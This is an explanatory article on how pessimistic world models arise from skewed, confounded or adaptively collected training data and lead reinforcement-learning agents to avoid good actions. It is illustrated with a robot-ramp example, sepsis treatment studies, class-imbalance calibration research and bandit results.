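# Pessimistic world models: how skewed training data leads an agent to avoid good actions

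## World models, training data and the two meanings of pessimism

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows an action. Given a situation and a candidate action, it predicts the next situation, the reward, and whether the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends there. An agent can use these predictions to compare actions without trying them, which saves time and avoids breakages. But if the model predicts a bad result, the agent avoids the action even if the result would not have been bad. A pessimistic model systematically predicts worse results for some actions than actually occur. The training data is one possible cause of these errors, because the model learns what an action leads to from recorded cases, which may be few or come from a clumsy operator.

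### The decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so remembering earlier ones doesn't help the agent.

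Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it can go down a ramp or take a long, safe route. If it takes the ramp, its reward is +10 if it arrives and −40 if it falls, and the true chance of a fall is 5%. The safe route always earns +4. The fork is the state, the two routes are the actions, and the 5% chance of a fall is one of the transition probabilities.

Most tasks involve many such choices in a row, so the agent tries to maximize the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. Return and immediate reward can favor different actions. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage and has a nearly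 empty battery. Flying off to recharge yields more reward over the whole mission, even though staying above a dense cluster of users yields more at first.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. Planning means using a model of the task to find good actions. In its simplest form, the agent picks the action with the highest computed value, $\arg\max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$.

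At the fork the task ends after one choice, so the discount plays no part and the sum is short:

$$Q(\text{ramp}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-40) = 7.5$$

The long route is worth 4 points per trip. Under the true model, the ramp is worth an average of 3.5 points more, even though one ramp trip in twenty ends in a fall. So a single fall is not evidence that the robot chose badly.

### What the model learns from its data

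The robot isn't given the 5% figure, so its world model has to learn it. The term "world model" has more than one meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on the task. The survey's own definition covers only the dynamics of the environment, and treats reward, discount and policy as separate things that use the model. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures in trained agents, uses a wider definition that includes observations, rewards and the end of the episode.

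The wider definition suits the study of avoidance better, because an error in any of those predictions can make an action look bad. A model of the fork might predict too many falls, or it might predict their frequency correctly but overestimate the penalty for each one. In a longer task, it might predict that the episode ends at the ramp when the robot would keep rolling, and so omit all later reward from the total.

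Real agents rarely see the full state. A robot's camera, for example, may not show what is behind a door. Many world models therefore compress the history of observations into an internal summary, called a latent state, and predict how it changes. With or without a latent state, training adjusts the model, $\hat{M}$, until it assigns high probability to the recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The basic version in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* minimises the average of $-\log \hat{M}(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ over all recorded steps.

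That average weights every recorded step equally and leaves out unrecorded ones. The model therefore depends on the data composition, meaning the shares of successes, failures, actions, situations and skill levels in the dataset. It also depends on the behaviour policy, which is the person or program that did the acting, and on coverage, which is how well the data sample the states and actions that a good policy would use. An operator who always drives the robot down the long route produces no data on the ramp. A novice who steers badly produces plenty of ramp runs, but too many of them include falls, which lowers the ramp's predicted value.

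The model still makes predictions where its training data has no coverage, because nothing in its design prevents it. In the overview, Murphy warns that a policy may query the model in states for which there are no data and learn the wrong thing from the unreliable prediction. The usual solution is to alternate between improving the model and acting in the world to collect more data. This is not possible in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset without new interaction.

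A model with a low average error can still mispredict the details that matter for control. Murphy describes this problem, known as objective mismatch, in models with limited capacity, which may reduce their error most by getting the background of an image right while predicting small moving objects poorly. A wheel slipping off the edge of a ramp, for example, takes up very few pixels, so predicting it wrongly adds little to the average error.

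### How an agent uses the predictions

An agent can use a world model to choose actions in two main ways. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to simulate many candidate action sequences from the current state, scores each by its predicted reward, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and searches again. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, does this with a learned model. In background planning, the model generates imagined experience and the agent trains a policy on it. The policy then chooses actions without a search.

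Search is slower than a policy trained in imagination, but it fits the decision to the present state and can use a new reward function without retraining the model. After somebody corrects a mistaken model, a searching agent behaves differently at its next decision, while an agent trained in imagination keeps the old misjudgement in its policy until it trains again.

The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the second approach to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber later trained policies inside a model-generated environment and transferred them to the real task. The best-known current line of work is Dreamer. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how Dreamer's critic learns to estimate long-term value from imagined sequences of steps, while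 its actor, the policy, learns to maximise the expected return.

Dreamer 4 shows how far an agent can rely on its model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a model on recorded video of people playing Minecraft, some of it paired with their mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained it to predict rewards and copy the players' actions, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences the model generated. The agent obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without any practice in the real game. Anything it learned about the consequences of departing from the players' habits therefore came from the model.

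For each imagined step in that last stage, the training rule compares the predicted return with the value expected in that state and uses only the sign of the difference. This matters for pessimism because a prediction slightly below the expected value counts against an action as much as one far below it. A second term in the rule keeps the policy close to the one copied from the human players.

Language models are the other current form of world model. Chu and colleagues include text-based simulation for planning, web use and social settings in what researchers now call world models. An agent that works on websites can describe a page and a proposed click to a language model, which predicts the likely result in text. Software mostly follows fixed rules, but an action can produce an error message or fail a permission check, so a predicted failure is often plausible. The prediction is also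 easy to check by running the program.

In many of these systems, one network both predicts outcomes and chooses actions. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents a method in which a single model proposes an action, generates a picture of the expected outcome and continues planning from that picture. Using one model is efficient, but it makes the cause of an avoided action harder to find, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the choice.

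### Error, markdown, reward and habit

Suppose the robot at the fork always takes the long route. Its model may be wrong. If it predicts a fall in 20% of ramp runs, the ramp's computed value is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-40) = 0$, so the robot goes the long way and loses 3.5 points a trip. This is pessimism as error, in which the model predicts worse outcomes than actually occur. Establishing it requires some knowledge of how often robots really fall.

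Researchers also use the word for a design rule, deliberate pessimism, which lowers an action's score in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theory, notes that the resulting policy avoids poorly sampled regions even if their true value is high. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the ramp's value at 7.5, but from only a handful of runs, so the rule subtracts 4. The ramp now scores 3.5 against a well-documented 4 for the long route, and the robot avoids the ramp despite having no false belief about it. The rule does not require a world model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to Q-learning, a method that estimates the values of actions directly.

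A deliberate reduction for uncertainty shrinks as ramp runs accumulate, but an error in the estimate may remain, because a thousand runs by a bad driver produce an estimate that has little uncertainty and is still too low. Both can also occur together, when a designer subtracts a safety margin from an estimate that was already too low. An observer who sees only that the agent avoids the ramp cannot tell how much each contributed.

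Both kinds of pessimism differ from a reward that punishes failure heavily. Suppose the robot's owner sets the penalty for a fall at 150 instead of 40. With the true 5% the ramp is worth $9.5 - 7.5 = 2$, and the long route is the right choice. Any penalty above 110 makes the long route better. The model is accurate and the robot does what its owner asked, though the owner may have asked for the wrong thing. In Bista's drone network, for example, too large a penalty on energy use produces drones that save their batteries but serve their users poorly. Better data about ramps would not change the robot's decision, but a better reward function might.

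The last possibility is that the robot avoids the ramp without predicting a fall, so there is no forecast to correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes model-free reinforcement learning as learning the best action for each state directly from interaction, without a model of the environment. The robot's policy may give the ramp a probability near zero because the robot trained this way and fell a few times early on, or because it learned by copying drivers who never used the ramp.

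This distinction is less sharp for agents trained in imagination. A Dreamer-type policy also acts without consulting the model, but it may avoid the ramp because of a false prediction during training or because of the human habits it started from. Explaining why such a policy gives the ramp a low probability therefore requires looking at how it was trained.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

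Derivations, controlled experiments and observations of systems in use each answer part of the question. A derivation shows what follows from stated assumptions. Given the numbers at the fork, for example, a robot that maximises predicted value and expects a fall in 20% of runs will avoid the ramp, but the derivation cannot show how often real datasets produce such a prediction. A controlled experiment can come closer, because the researcher decides what differs between two conditions and can measure the true outcomes. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator itself on five simulated control tasks, which provides a baseline for how much performance the agent loses by using a learned model. The same approach can isolate the effect of data composition if only the mix of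 data changes. However, its results come from simulators or small tasks, and Murphy cautions that reinforcement-learning experiments vary so much that valid conclusions are hard to draw. Observations of systems in use are more realistic and can establish that a deployed agent avoids some action. They are weakest at identifying the cause, because an error, a markdown, a harsh reward and a habit can all produce the same behaviour, and there is no record of how an action would have turned out if the agent never takes it.

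## How skewed data produces a low prediction, and how planning turns it into avoidance

At the fork, the robot compares two numbers. If its model predicts a fall with probability $p$, the ramp's value is

$$Q(\text{ramp}) = 10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p$$

and the long route is worth 4. The two values meet at $p = 0.12$. A robot whose model predicts an 11% chance of a fall takes the ramp every time, and one whose model predicts 13% never takes it. The true figure is 5%, so the model can overstate the risk up to 2.4 times with no effect on behaviour, and anything beyond that ends the robot's use of the ramp.

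The jump comes from the planning rule, which picks whichever option scores higher. The ramp's computed value falls smoothly, by half a point for each extra percentage point of predicted risk, but the agent changes its choice only when that value drops below the other option's. Underestimating the risk does no harm here, because a model that predicts no falls also sends the robot down the ramp. It would be the harmful error at a fork where the ramp was the worse route.

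How much error it takes depends on the stakes. For an action that earns $G$ when it succeeds and loses $L$ when it fails, compared with an alternative worth $A$, the agent switches at

$$p^* = \frac{G - A}{G + L}$$

When the penalty for failure is larger, a smaller bias is enough to cause avoidance. If the penalty for a fall were 90 points instead of 40, the threshold would drop to 6%. The ramp would still be the better route, worth 5 points compared with 4 for the other, but an agent whose model predicted a 7% chance of falling would avoid it.

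### A log with too many failures

Suppose the robot's owners store every fall for study and delete most uneventful runs to save space. Out of 1,000 ramp runs, 50 end in a fall and 950 do not. The owners keep all 50 falls and one in five of the successes, which leaves 190 successes. A model trained on these 240 runs learns a fall probability of 20.8%. The ramp's estimated value is now −0.4, so the robot goes the long way.

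The general rule is simplest in odds, the probability of a fall divided by the probability of no fall. If failures stay in the log at $k$ times the rate of successes, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the learned probability. In the example, true odds of 1 to 19 become 5 to 19. The 12% threshold corresponds to odds of 3 to 22, so the robot abandons the ramp once $k$ exceeds about 2.6.

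| Over-representation of falls ($k$) | Learned fall probability | Ramp's computed value | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.5 | Ramp |
| 2 | 9.5% | 5.2 | Ramp |
| 3 | 13.6% | 3.2 | Long route |
| 5 | 20.8% | −0.4 | Long route |
| 19 | 50.0% | −15 | Long route |

The robot still takes very safe actions. With $k = 5$, a ramp with a true fall rate of 1% gets a prediction of 4.8%, which is low enough for the robot to use it. It wrongly avoids ramps with a true fall rate between about 2.7% and 12%. The rule assumes that a run's chance of staying in the log depends only on how it ended.

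Engineers often create the mix in the last row of the table on purpose. When one outcome is rare, they balance the training set so that half the cases show it. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured how balancing affects models that predict a patient's risk. They tried random undersampling, which discards cases of the common outcome; random oversampling, which duplicates cases of the rare one; and SMOTE, which makes artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. They fitted logistic regression models to simulated patients in 24 scenarios, with 2,000 runs of each, and tested them on 100,000 new simulated patients per scenario.

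Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant added to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. Multiplying odds by $k$ adds $\ln k$ to the log-odds, so the rule above implies an intercept of about $-\ln k$. When 1% of patients have the outcome, balancing makes $k$ 99 and the expected intercept about −4.6. The median intercepts in the simulations were −4.5 or lower. When 10% have the outcome, the expected intercept is about −2.2, and the medians were −2.1 or lower. Models trained on the original data had medians between −0.05 and 0.03.

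The case study used real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near an ovary, about 20% of whom had malignant tumours. Without balancing, the intercept was about 0.05. With balancing, the intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, and the odds rule gives −1.44. A shift of that size raises the prediction for a woman whose true risk is 10% to about 32%.

Balancing did not improve the models' ability to rank patients. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 in the ovarian data. A developer who checked only this measure would miss the inflated risk estimates. But a planner multiplies the probability by a payoff, so the probability itself has to be right. Inflated risk would lead to unnecessary surgery in the clinic, and it leads to an unnecessary detour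 at the fork. Recalibrating the simulated models removed nearly all of the shift.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested balancing on models more flexible than logistic regression, including boosted trees, random forests and a neural network, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing again gave no general gain in ranking, and it worsened the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

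The odds rule predicted the intercepts well for undersampling but less well for oversampling. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, the rule gives an intercept of −3.2, and the two undersampled models had intercepts of −3.4 and −3.5. For death within 48 hours in intensive care, the rule gives −3.0. Undersampling produced a close −3.16, but oversampling produced only −0.91. A flexible model can fit the duplicated cases one by one without raising its estimate for every similar patient, which may explain the gap. One random forest, trained to predict low blood sugar, had an intercept of −2.73 before any balancing.

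So for a large neural network, $k$ gives only a first estimate of the distortion. Both studies also show only that a skewed mix of outcomes inflates predicted risk. Whether the agent then avoids the action depends on its choice rule.

### Runs recorded in bad conditions

A log can be complete and accurate and still mislead. Suppose the robot falls on 20% of ramp runs when the ramp is wet and on 2% when it is dry. The drivers who produced the log used the ramp mainly on rainy days, when the long route floods, so 90% of the logged ramp runs are wet. Nobody wrote down the weather. The model learns the average over the log:

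$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 18.2\%$$

At that rate the ramp is worth 0.9, and the robot avoids it. But the robot will work somewhere drier, where the ramp is wet only 20% of the time. The robot's real fall rate there would be 5.6% and the ramp would be worth 7.2, so the robot loses 3.2 points on every trip by avoiding it.

Statisticians call this confounding. Wetness affects both the driver's choice of the ramp and the result of the run, so the model treats falls partly caused by rain as the effect of the ramp alone. Recording the weather would correct the estimate, although collecting more runs of the same kind would not. With the weather recorded, the model could learn separate fall rates for wet and dry conditions, and the robot would take the ramp when it is dry and the long route when it is wet. That policy earns an average of 8 points a trip, more than always using the ramp.

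Medical records have this problem on a large scale, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient is. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review, describes it as the core difficulty in intensive care, where the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture.

Suppose a treatment cuts deaths among very ill patients from 40% to 30%, and among mildly ill patients from 6% to 5%. Doctors give it mostly to the very ill, who make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. Overall, 25% of treated patients die, compared with 12.8% of untreated patients. A learner without data on how ill each patient was would conclude that the treatment nearly doubles the death rate, even though it lowers the rate in both groups.

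Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this mechanism in real patient records. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers divided 21,189 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states. The learner could choose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. It received a reward of +1 if the patient left hospital alive and −1 if the patient died.

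If a state mixes very ill and less ill patients, the less ill ones tend to have received less treatment and survived more often. The learner treats all patients in the state the same, so it recommends the lower dose for everyone. Liu and colleagues showed that the usual way of forming states mixed patients like this. Within a state, patients in septic shock had typically received quite different vasopressor doses from patients not in shock, so their doctors must have been acting on information that the state left out. When the team rebuilt the states around the measurements most closely tied to treatment and outcome, the doses within each state became much more similar.

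The evidence that the learner undertreats is partly indirect, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared on other doses. Avoidance also varied between patients. Even with the improved states, the learned fluid policy was closer to giving no treatment than to the doctors' practice, but for patients in septic shock it chose the largest fluid volumes more often than the doctors did.

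A better state representation can include only variables that were recorded. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, warns that no observational analysis can remove confounding by severity when the treatment is a sign of how ill the patient is. Zhao notes that conservative offline methods limit a policy's reliance on actions with little data but cannot recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. *Medical world models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate world model can amplify the bias in its training records.

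Sometimes the data omits the intention behind an action. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes this problem with stopping vasopressors. Some patients come off the drugs because they are recovering and others because doctors and family have moved to comfort care, but the records don't label which is which. A learner could easily conclude that stopping the drugs is deadly, and so avoid stopping them even for a patient who is getting better.

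Confounding can also make predictions too optimistic. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recounts a case in which models could learn that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals are more likely to give asthmatic patients intensive care. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) examined a learned sepsis policy in 99 states where doctors commonly give no vasopressors, and the policy recommended them in 87. In one state it examined, the recommended action looked perfect because it had been tried on only six patients and all of them survived, while 148 patients survived and 13 died after the usual action.

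The direction of the error depends on how the logged conditions compare with those the agent will face. An action will look too dangerous if people mostly took it when things were already going badly, and too safe if they reserved it for easy cases.

### Clumsy drivers and steeper ramps

The drivers' skill matters as well as their choice of route. Suppose novices fall on 15% of their ramp runs, while the robot would fall on only 5% if it steered itself. If the log records only "took the ramp" and the result, the model can't separate the effect of the ramp from the effect of the driving. A model trained only on novice runs assigns the ramp a value of 2.5. If the log also includes expert runs, which end in a fall 5% of the time, the robot avoids the ramp once novice runs make up more than 70% of the log.

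The model could learn which steering movements lead to falls if the log recorded every movement and contained enough examples of good steering. A log of novices may not contain enough of these examples.

Poor skill can also lower the ramp's estimated value through the choices novices make after it. Suppose the ramp leads to a junction where a left turn reaches the goal and a right turn earns nothing, and the novices turn right half the time. Even with the true fall rate of 5%, the average return in their logs is $0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 40 = 2.75$. An agent that values the ramp by these returns takes the long route. An agent that uses the model to plan through the junction assumes a left turn and gets the correct 7.5. Both agents have accurate data about the ramp, but the first computes $Q^\pi$, which assumes later choices follow the novices' policy $\pi$, while the second computes the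 value under the best policy.

Bad results can also spread from one situation to another that resembles it. A model has to generalise, since no two situations are identical, and it does so by letting data from similar cases influence its prediction. Suppose the log contains 100 runs on a steep ramp, with 40 falls, and five runs on a gentle ramp, with none. If each steep run counts for a fraction $w$ of a gentle one, the predicted fall rate on the gentle ramp is

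$$\hat p = \frac{40w}{5 + 100w}$$

This passes 12% once $w$ is just over 2%, so the robot avoids the gentle ramp even if the model treats the two ramps as almost unrelated. Data from the gentle ramp itself protect against this. With 100 runs there, five of them ending in falls, $w$ would have to exceed 25% for the robot to avoid the ramp.

The mixed states in the sepsis study are an example of this generalisation, since one group's deaths count fully towards another group's predictions. Generalisation can also make predictions too optimistic. For example, a log full of gentle-ramp successes would make the steep ramp look too safe. Predictions become too pessimistic when failures dominate the well-recorded cases and the action being evaluated has few records of its own.

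### Small errors over many steps

So far the model has predicted the result of the whole ramp at once. Most world models predict one short step at a time, and the planner chains the steps together. Suppose the ramp takes ten steps, with a 0.5% chance of a fall at each. The robot gets down safely with probability $0.995^{10} = 0.951$, and the ramp is worth about 7.6. If the model has learned a 2% chance of a fall at each step, it predicts a safe arrival with probability $0.98^{10} = 0.817$, and the ramp's value drops to 0.85. The threshold is a fall chance of about 1.3% per step.

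This is another case of objective mismatch. An error of 1.5 percentage points per step barely changes the model's average error, but it reverses the robot's choice when the planner adds up all the steps of the route.

Whether an error changes the robot's choice therefore depends on the length of the route. At 0.5% a step, the ramp is worth taking up to 25 steps, but at 2% the robot refuses any ramp longer than six. A robot with a biased model can choose well on short tasks and still avoid long ones, which an observer might mistake for a lack of ability or a dislike of long routes.

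Over-representation of failures can produce an error of this size. If the log keeps steps that end in a fall at four times their natural rate, a model trained on it learns a chance of falling of just under 2% when the true chance is 0.5%. Real errors may vary from step to step, and they partly cancel along the route if some are too high and others too low, but a skewed log pushes them all in the same direction.

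### Expecting to choose badly later

Errors about future steps don't always affect the value of earlier ones, because a planner that assumes it will choose well later is partly protected from them. Suppose a path to the +10 goal passes several open holes in a row. Driving into a hole gives a reward of −40, but the robot can always steer round them. Its planner takes the best available action at each step, so every point on the path is worth 10 and the holes don't affect the decision to enter it. This doesn't help with dangers the robot can't avoid, such as the fixed chance of a fall on the ramp.

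Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, asked what happens when an agent drops this assumption. They were looking for an explanation of anxiety disorders, in which people often avoid situations that are a long way from any actual threat. Their model uses a rule from earlier work in machine learning called the β-pessimistic backup. A backup is the step in which a planner works out the value of a state from the values of the actions available there. In the notation of Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, the rule is

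$$V(s) = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a) + \beta \min_a Q(s,a)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary planning. With $\beta = 1$ the agent assumes that it will take the worst possible action at every later step. This assumption is false, because the agent takes the action it values most when it reaches each step.

On the path with the holes, a $\beta$ of 0.1 is enough to change the decision. Just before the last hole, the state is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-40) = 5$. Before the last two holes it is worth $0.9 \times 5 - 4 = 0.5$, and before the last three it is worth −3.55. If an alternative route is worth 4, the robot will enter a path with one hole but not a path with two, even though its model of the path is correct and it would never drive into either hole.

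Zorowitz and colleagues showed the same spread on a grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square. For an agent with no pessimism, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those right beside it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, negative values spread out from the harmful square. With $\beta$ at 1, they spread further, and the agent took a long detour around the harmful square.

They also simulated a gambling task in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon but lose the round's earnings if it bursts before they cash out. Earlier experiments had found that more anxious people tend to stop sooner. The simulated agents also stopped sooner as they became more pessimistic, because they expected to miss the right moment to stop if they kept pumping.

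A person who simply overestimated the chance of a burst would also cash out early, so the balloon task cannot show which belief is responsible. An experiment by Fung and colleagues, in which participants gathered rewards while a virtual predator approached, better separates the two explanations. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. Zorowitz and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, since their agent trusts its current choice and expects only its later ones to go wrong. A general overestimate of danger should have made anxious people flee earlier from both kinds of predator.

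The researchers also discuss a planning task in which the best route begins with a large loss, such as 70 points, and then more than recovers it. People tend to avoid that route. An earlier explanation is that they stop thinking about a route once they see the loss, so they never consider the gain that follows. In the pessimistic model, they consider the gain but expect to miss it by making a bad choice. The researchers suggest testing the two explanations by changing only the rewards that come after the loss. People who had stopped thinking about the route at the loss would behave as before, but under the pessimistic model, more people would accept the loss as the later gains grew.

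Zorowitz and colleagues set the degree of pessimism by hand, rather than deriving it from skewed training data, and compared the resulting behaviour with published experiments. In the junction example, the pessimism comes from the data. An agent that values a route by what novice drivers went on to do also assumes that later choices will be bad, as often as they were in its log, and the low values spread back along the route in the same way.

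Pessimism about transitions concerns how the world responds to the agent's actions, rather than what the agent will choose. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicted that, at each hole, the robot would slide in 10% of the time however well it steered. Seen from the start of the path, the values would still be 5, 0.5 and −3.55. But right in front of the last hole, the robot would value steering round it at 5 if it expected this risk of sliding, and at the full 10 if it only expected to choose badly later. Mahajan and Seymour connect pessimism about transitions to robust planning, in which the agent considers a set of plausible transition models and picks the policy that does best under the worst of them.

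A Princeton senior thesis, *Two Types of Pessimism in Anxiety* (2026), tries to measure the two kinds of pessimism separately in people. One parameter in its model distorts the person's assumed future choices, and another distorts the assumed transition probabilities. An online sample of people without a clinical diagnosis completed a two-stage decision task and questionnaires about their confidence in solving problems and their sense of control over events. The fitted parameters gave preliminary evidence that the two kinds are distinct. But a fuller version of the model, which also estimated how fast people learned from trial to trial, did not reproduce the pattern, probably because changes in one parameter could offset changes in another during fitting.

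In an artificial agent, these two errors need different fixes. More data from the ramp can correct a false belief about how often robots slide, but it won't help a planner that already has the right probabilities and assumes it will steer badly later.

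## Why an avoided action stays misjudged, and what exploration guarantees

A robot that avoids the ramp never collects the data that would correct a false belief about it. A robot that overestimates the ramp's safety will try it, see how often it falls and adjust, but one that overestimates the danger will go the long way and keep its error. As a result, a group of robots whose early guesses were right on average ends up too pessimistic.

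### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. They argued that repeating what worked and dropping what failed is enough to bias a learner against risky and new options, even if the learner has no dislike of risk. This was their explanation for why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and change. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor.

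The bias appears even if a learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that first observes two payoffs from an option with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it takes ten more samples, and if not, only one more. It then averages all its samples. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners end with an estimate below the true mean (an exact calculation gives 58.5%).

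For $k$ first samples, followed by $h$ more if their average exceeds a cut-off $c$ and $l$ more if it doesn't, the expected final average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}\left(\frac{k}{k+h}-\frac{k}{k+l}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and the two fractions are the shares of the final sample that come from the first round, after a good start and after a bad one. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable and as the two sample sizes move apart, and it is zero when they are equal. It also depends on the cut-off. Lowering $c$ from 0 to −1 in the example shrinks the bias to −0.052, because few first averages fall that low. An option that is far better than its alternative therefore suffers less than one that is only slightly better.

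An avoided action stays misjudged because its first samples keep more weight when fewer samples follow. Suppose later payoffs have an expected value of 0. If the first two payoffs average +1 and the agent takes ten more, the expected average falls to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the agent takes only one more, the expected average rises only to −2/3. In general, let $w$ be the share of all samples that come from the first round. The expected final average equals the true mean plus the covariance between $w$ and the first average. When a good start leads to more sampling, $w$ is low whenever the first average is high, so the covariance is negative and the expected final average is below the true mean.

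Denrell proves this for any distribution of payoffs, and also for learners that give recent payoffs more weight. The bias reverses if a bad start leads to more sampling, so an engineer who tests a ramp more thoroughly after early falls will, on average, rate it slightly too highly. Nie, Tian and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). When a clinical trial assigns more patients to treatments that do well early, the average observed effect of each treatment understates its true effect. They also proposed a statistical correction that reduced the bias in their experiments.

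A learner that applies Bayes' theorem takes sample size into account, but this removes only part of the problem. Denrell's Bayesian learners face options whose true means follow a normal distribution around 0, and they know this distribution. Their final beliefs average exactly 0, because a rational learner can't predict which way new data will move its own belief. Yet under the same rule of ten more samples or one, 53.4% of learners finished with a belief below 0 when the payoff noise had a variance of 1, and 57.7% did when the variance was 5. Only half of the options had true means below 0. The average is still 0 because the low beliefs rest on few samples and stay close to 0, while the high ones rest on many samples and can be further from it.

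All of these learners take at least one sample a round. If they continue, the bias fades because the average of many payoffs approaches the true mean, but an agent that stops sampling keeps its error.

### A robot that gives up after one fall

A greedy agent, which always takes the action it currently believes best, can stop sampling very early. Suppose a greedy robot arrives at the fork with no log, only a prior belief about the ramp's fall rate. Its prior is a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which carries the same weight as ten earlier runs with one fall. After $f$ falls in $n$ runs, the fall rate it expects is

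$$\frac{1+f}{10+n}$$

The robot starts with an expected fall rate of 10%. At that rate the ramp is worth 5, compared with 4 for the long route, so it takes the ramp. If it first falls on its sixth run, the expected rate becomes 2/16, or 12.5%, which is just above the 12% threshold, so the robot switches to the long route and never returns. If it first falls on its seventh run, the rate becomes 2/17, or 11.8%, and it keeps taking the ramp.

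With a true fall rate of 5%, a robot has a $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26.5%, chance of falling at least once in its first six runs, and a single fall that early makes it abandon the better route for good. Others stop later, after two falls in their first 14 runs or three in their first 23, which brings the total that abandon the route to about 34%. Robots still using the ramp after 50 runs have less than a 1% chance of ever abandoning it.

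The robot's belief is reasonable, since 12.5% is the correct Bayesian estimate from one fall in six runs with this prior. Its mistake is to choose as if it could learn nothing more. Sharing data doesn't help if every robot in a fleet follows the same rule, because one fall in the fleet's first six runs makes them all avoid the action.

Theorists study this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved what they describe as the first general results on the failure of greedy agents. They were motivated by review sites, where each customer reads the earlier reviews and picks whatever looks best. Greedy agents fail with substantial probability even when they start with many samples of each option, and moderate optimism or pessimism doesn't eliminate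 the problem.

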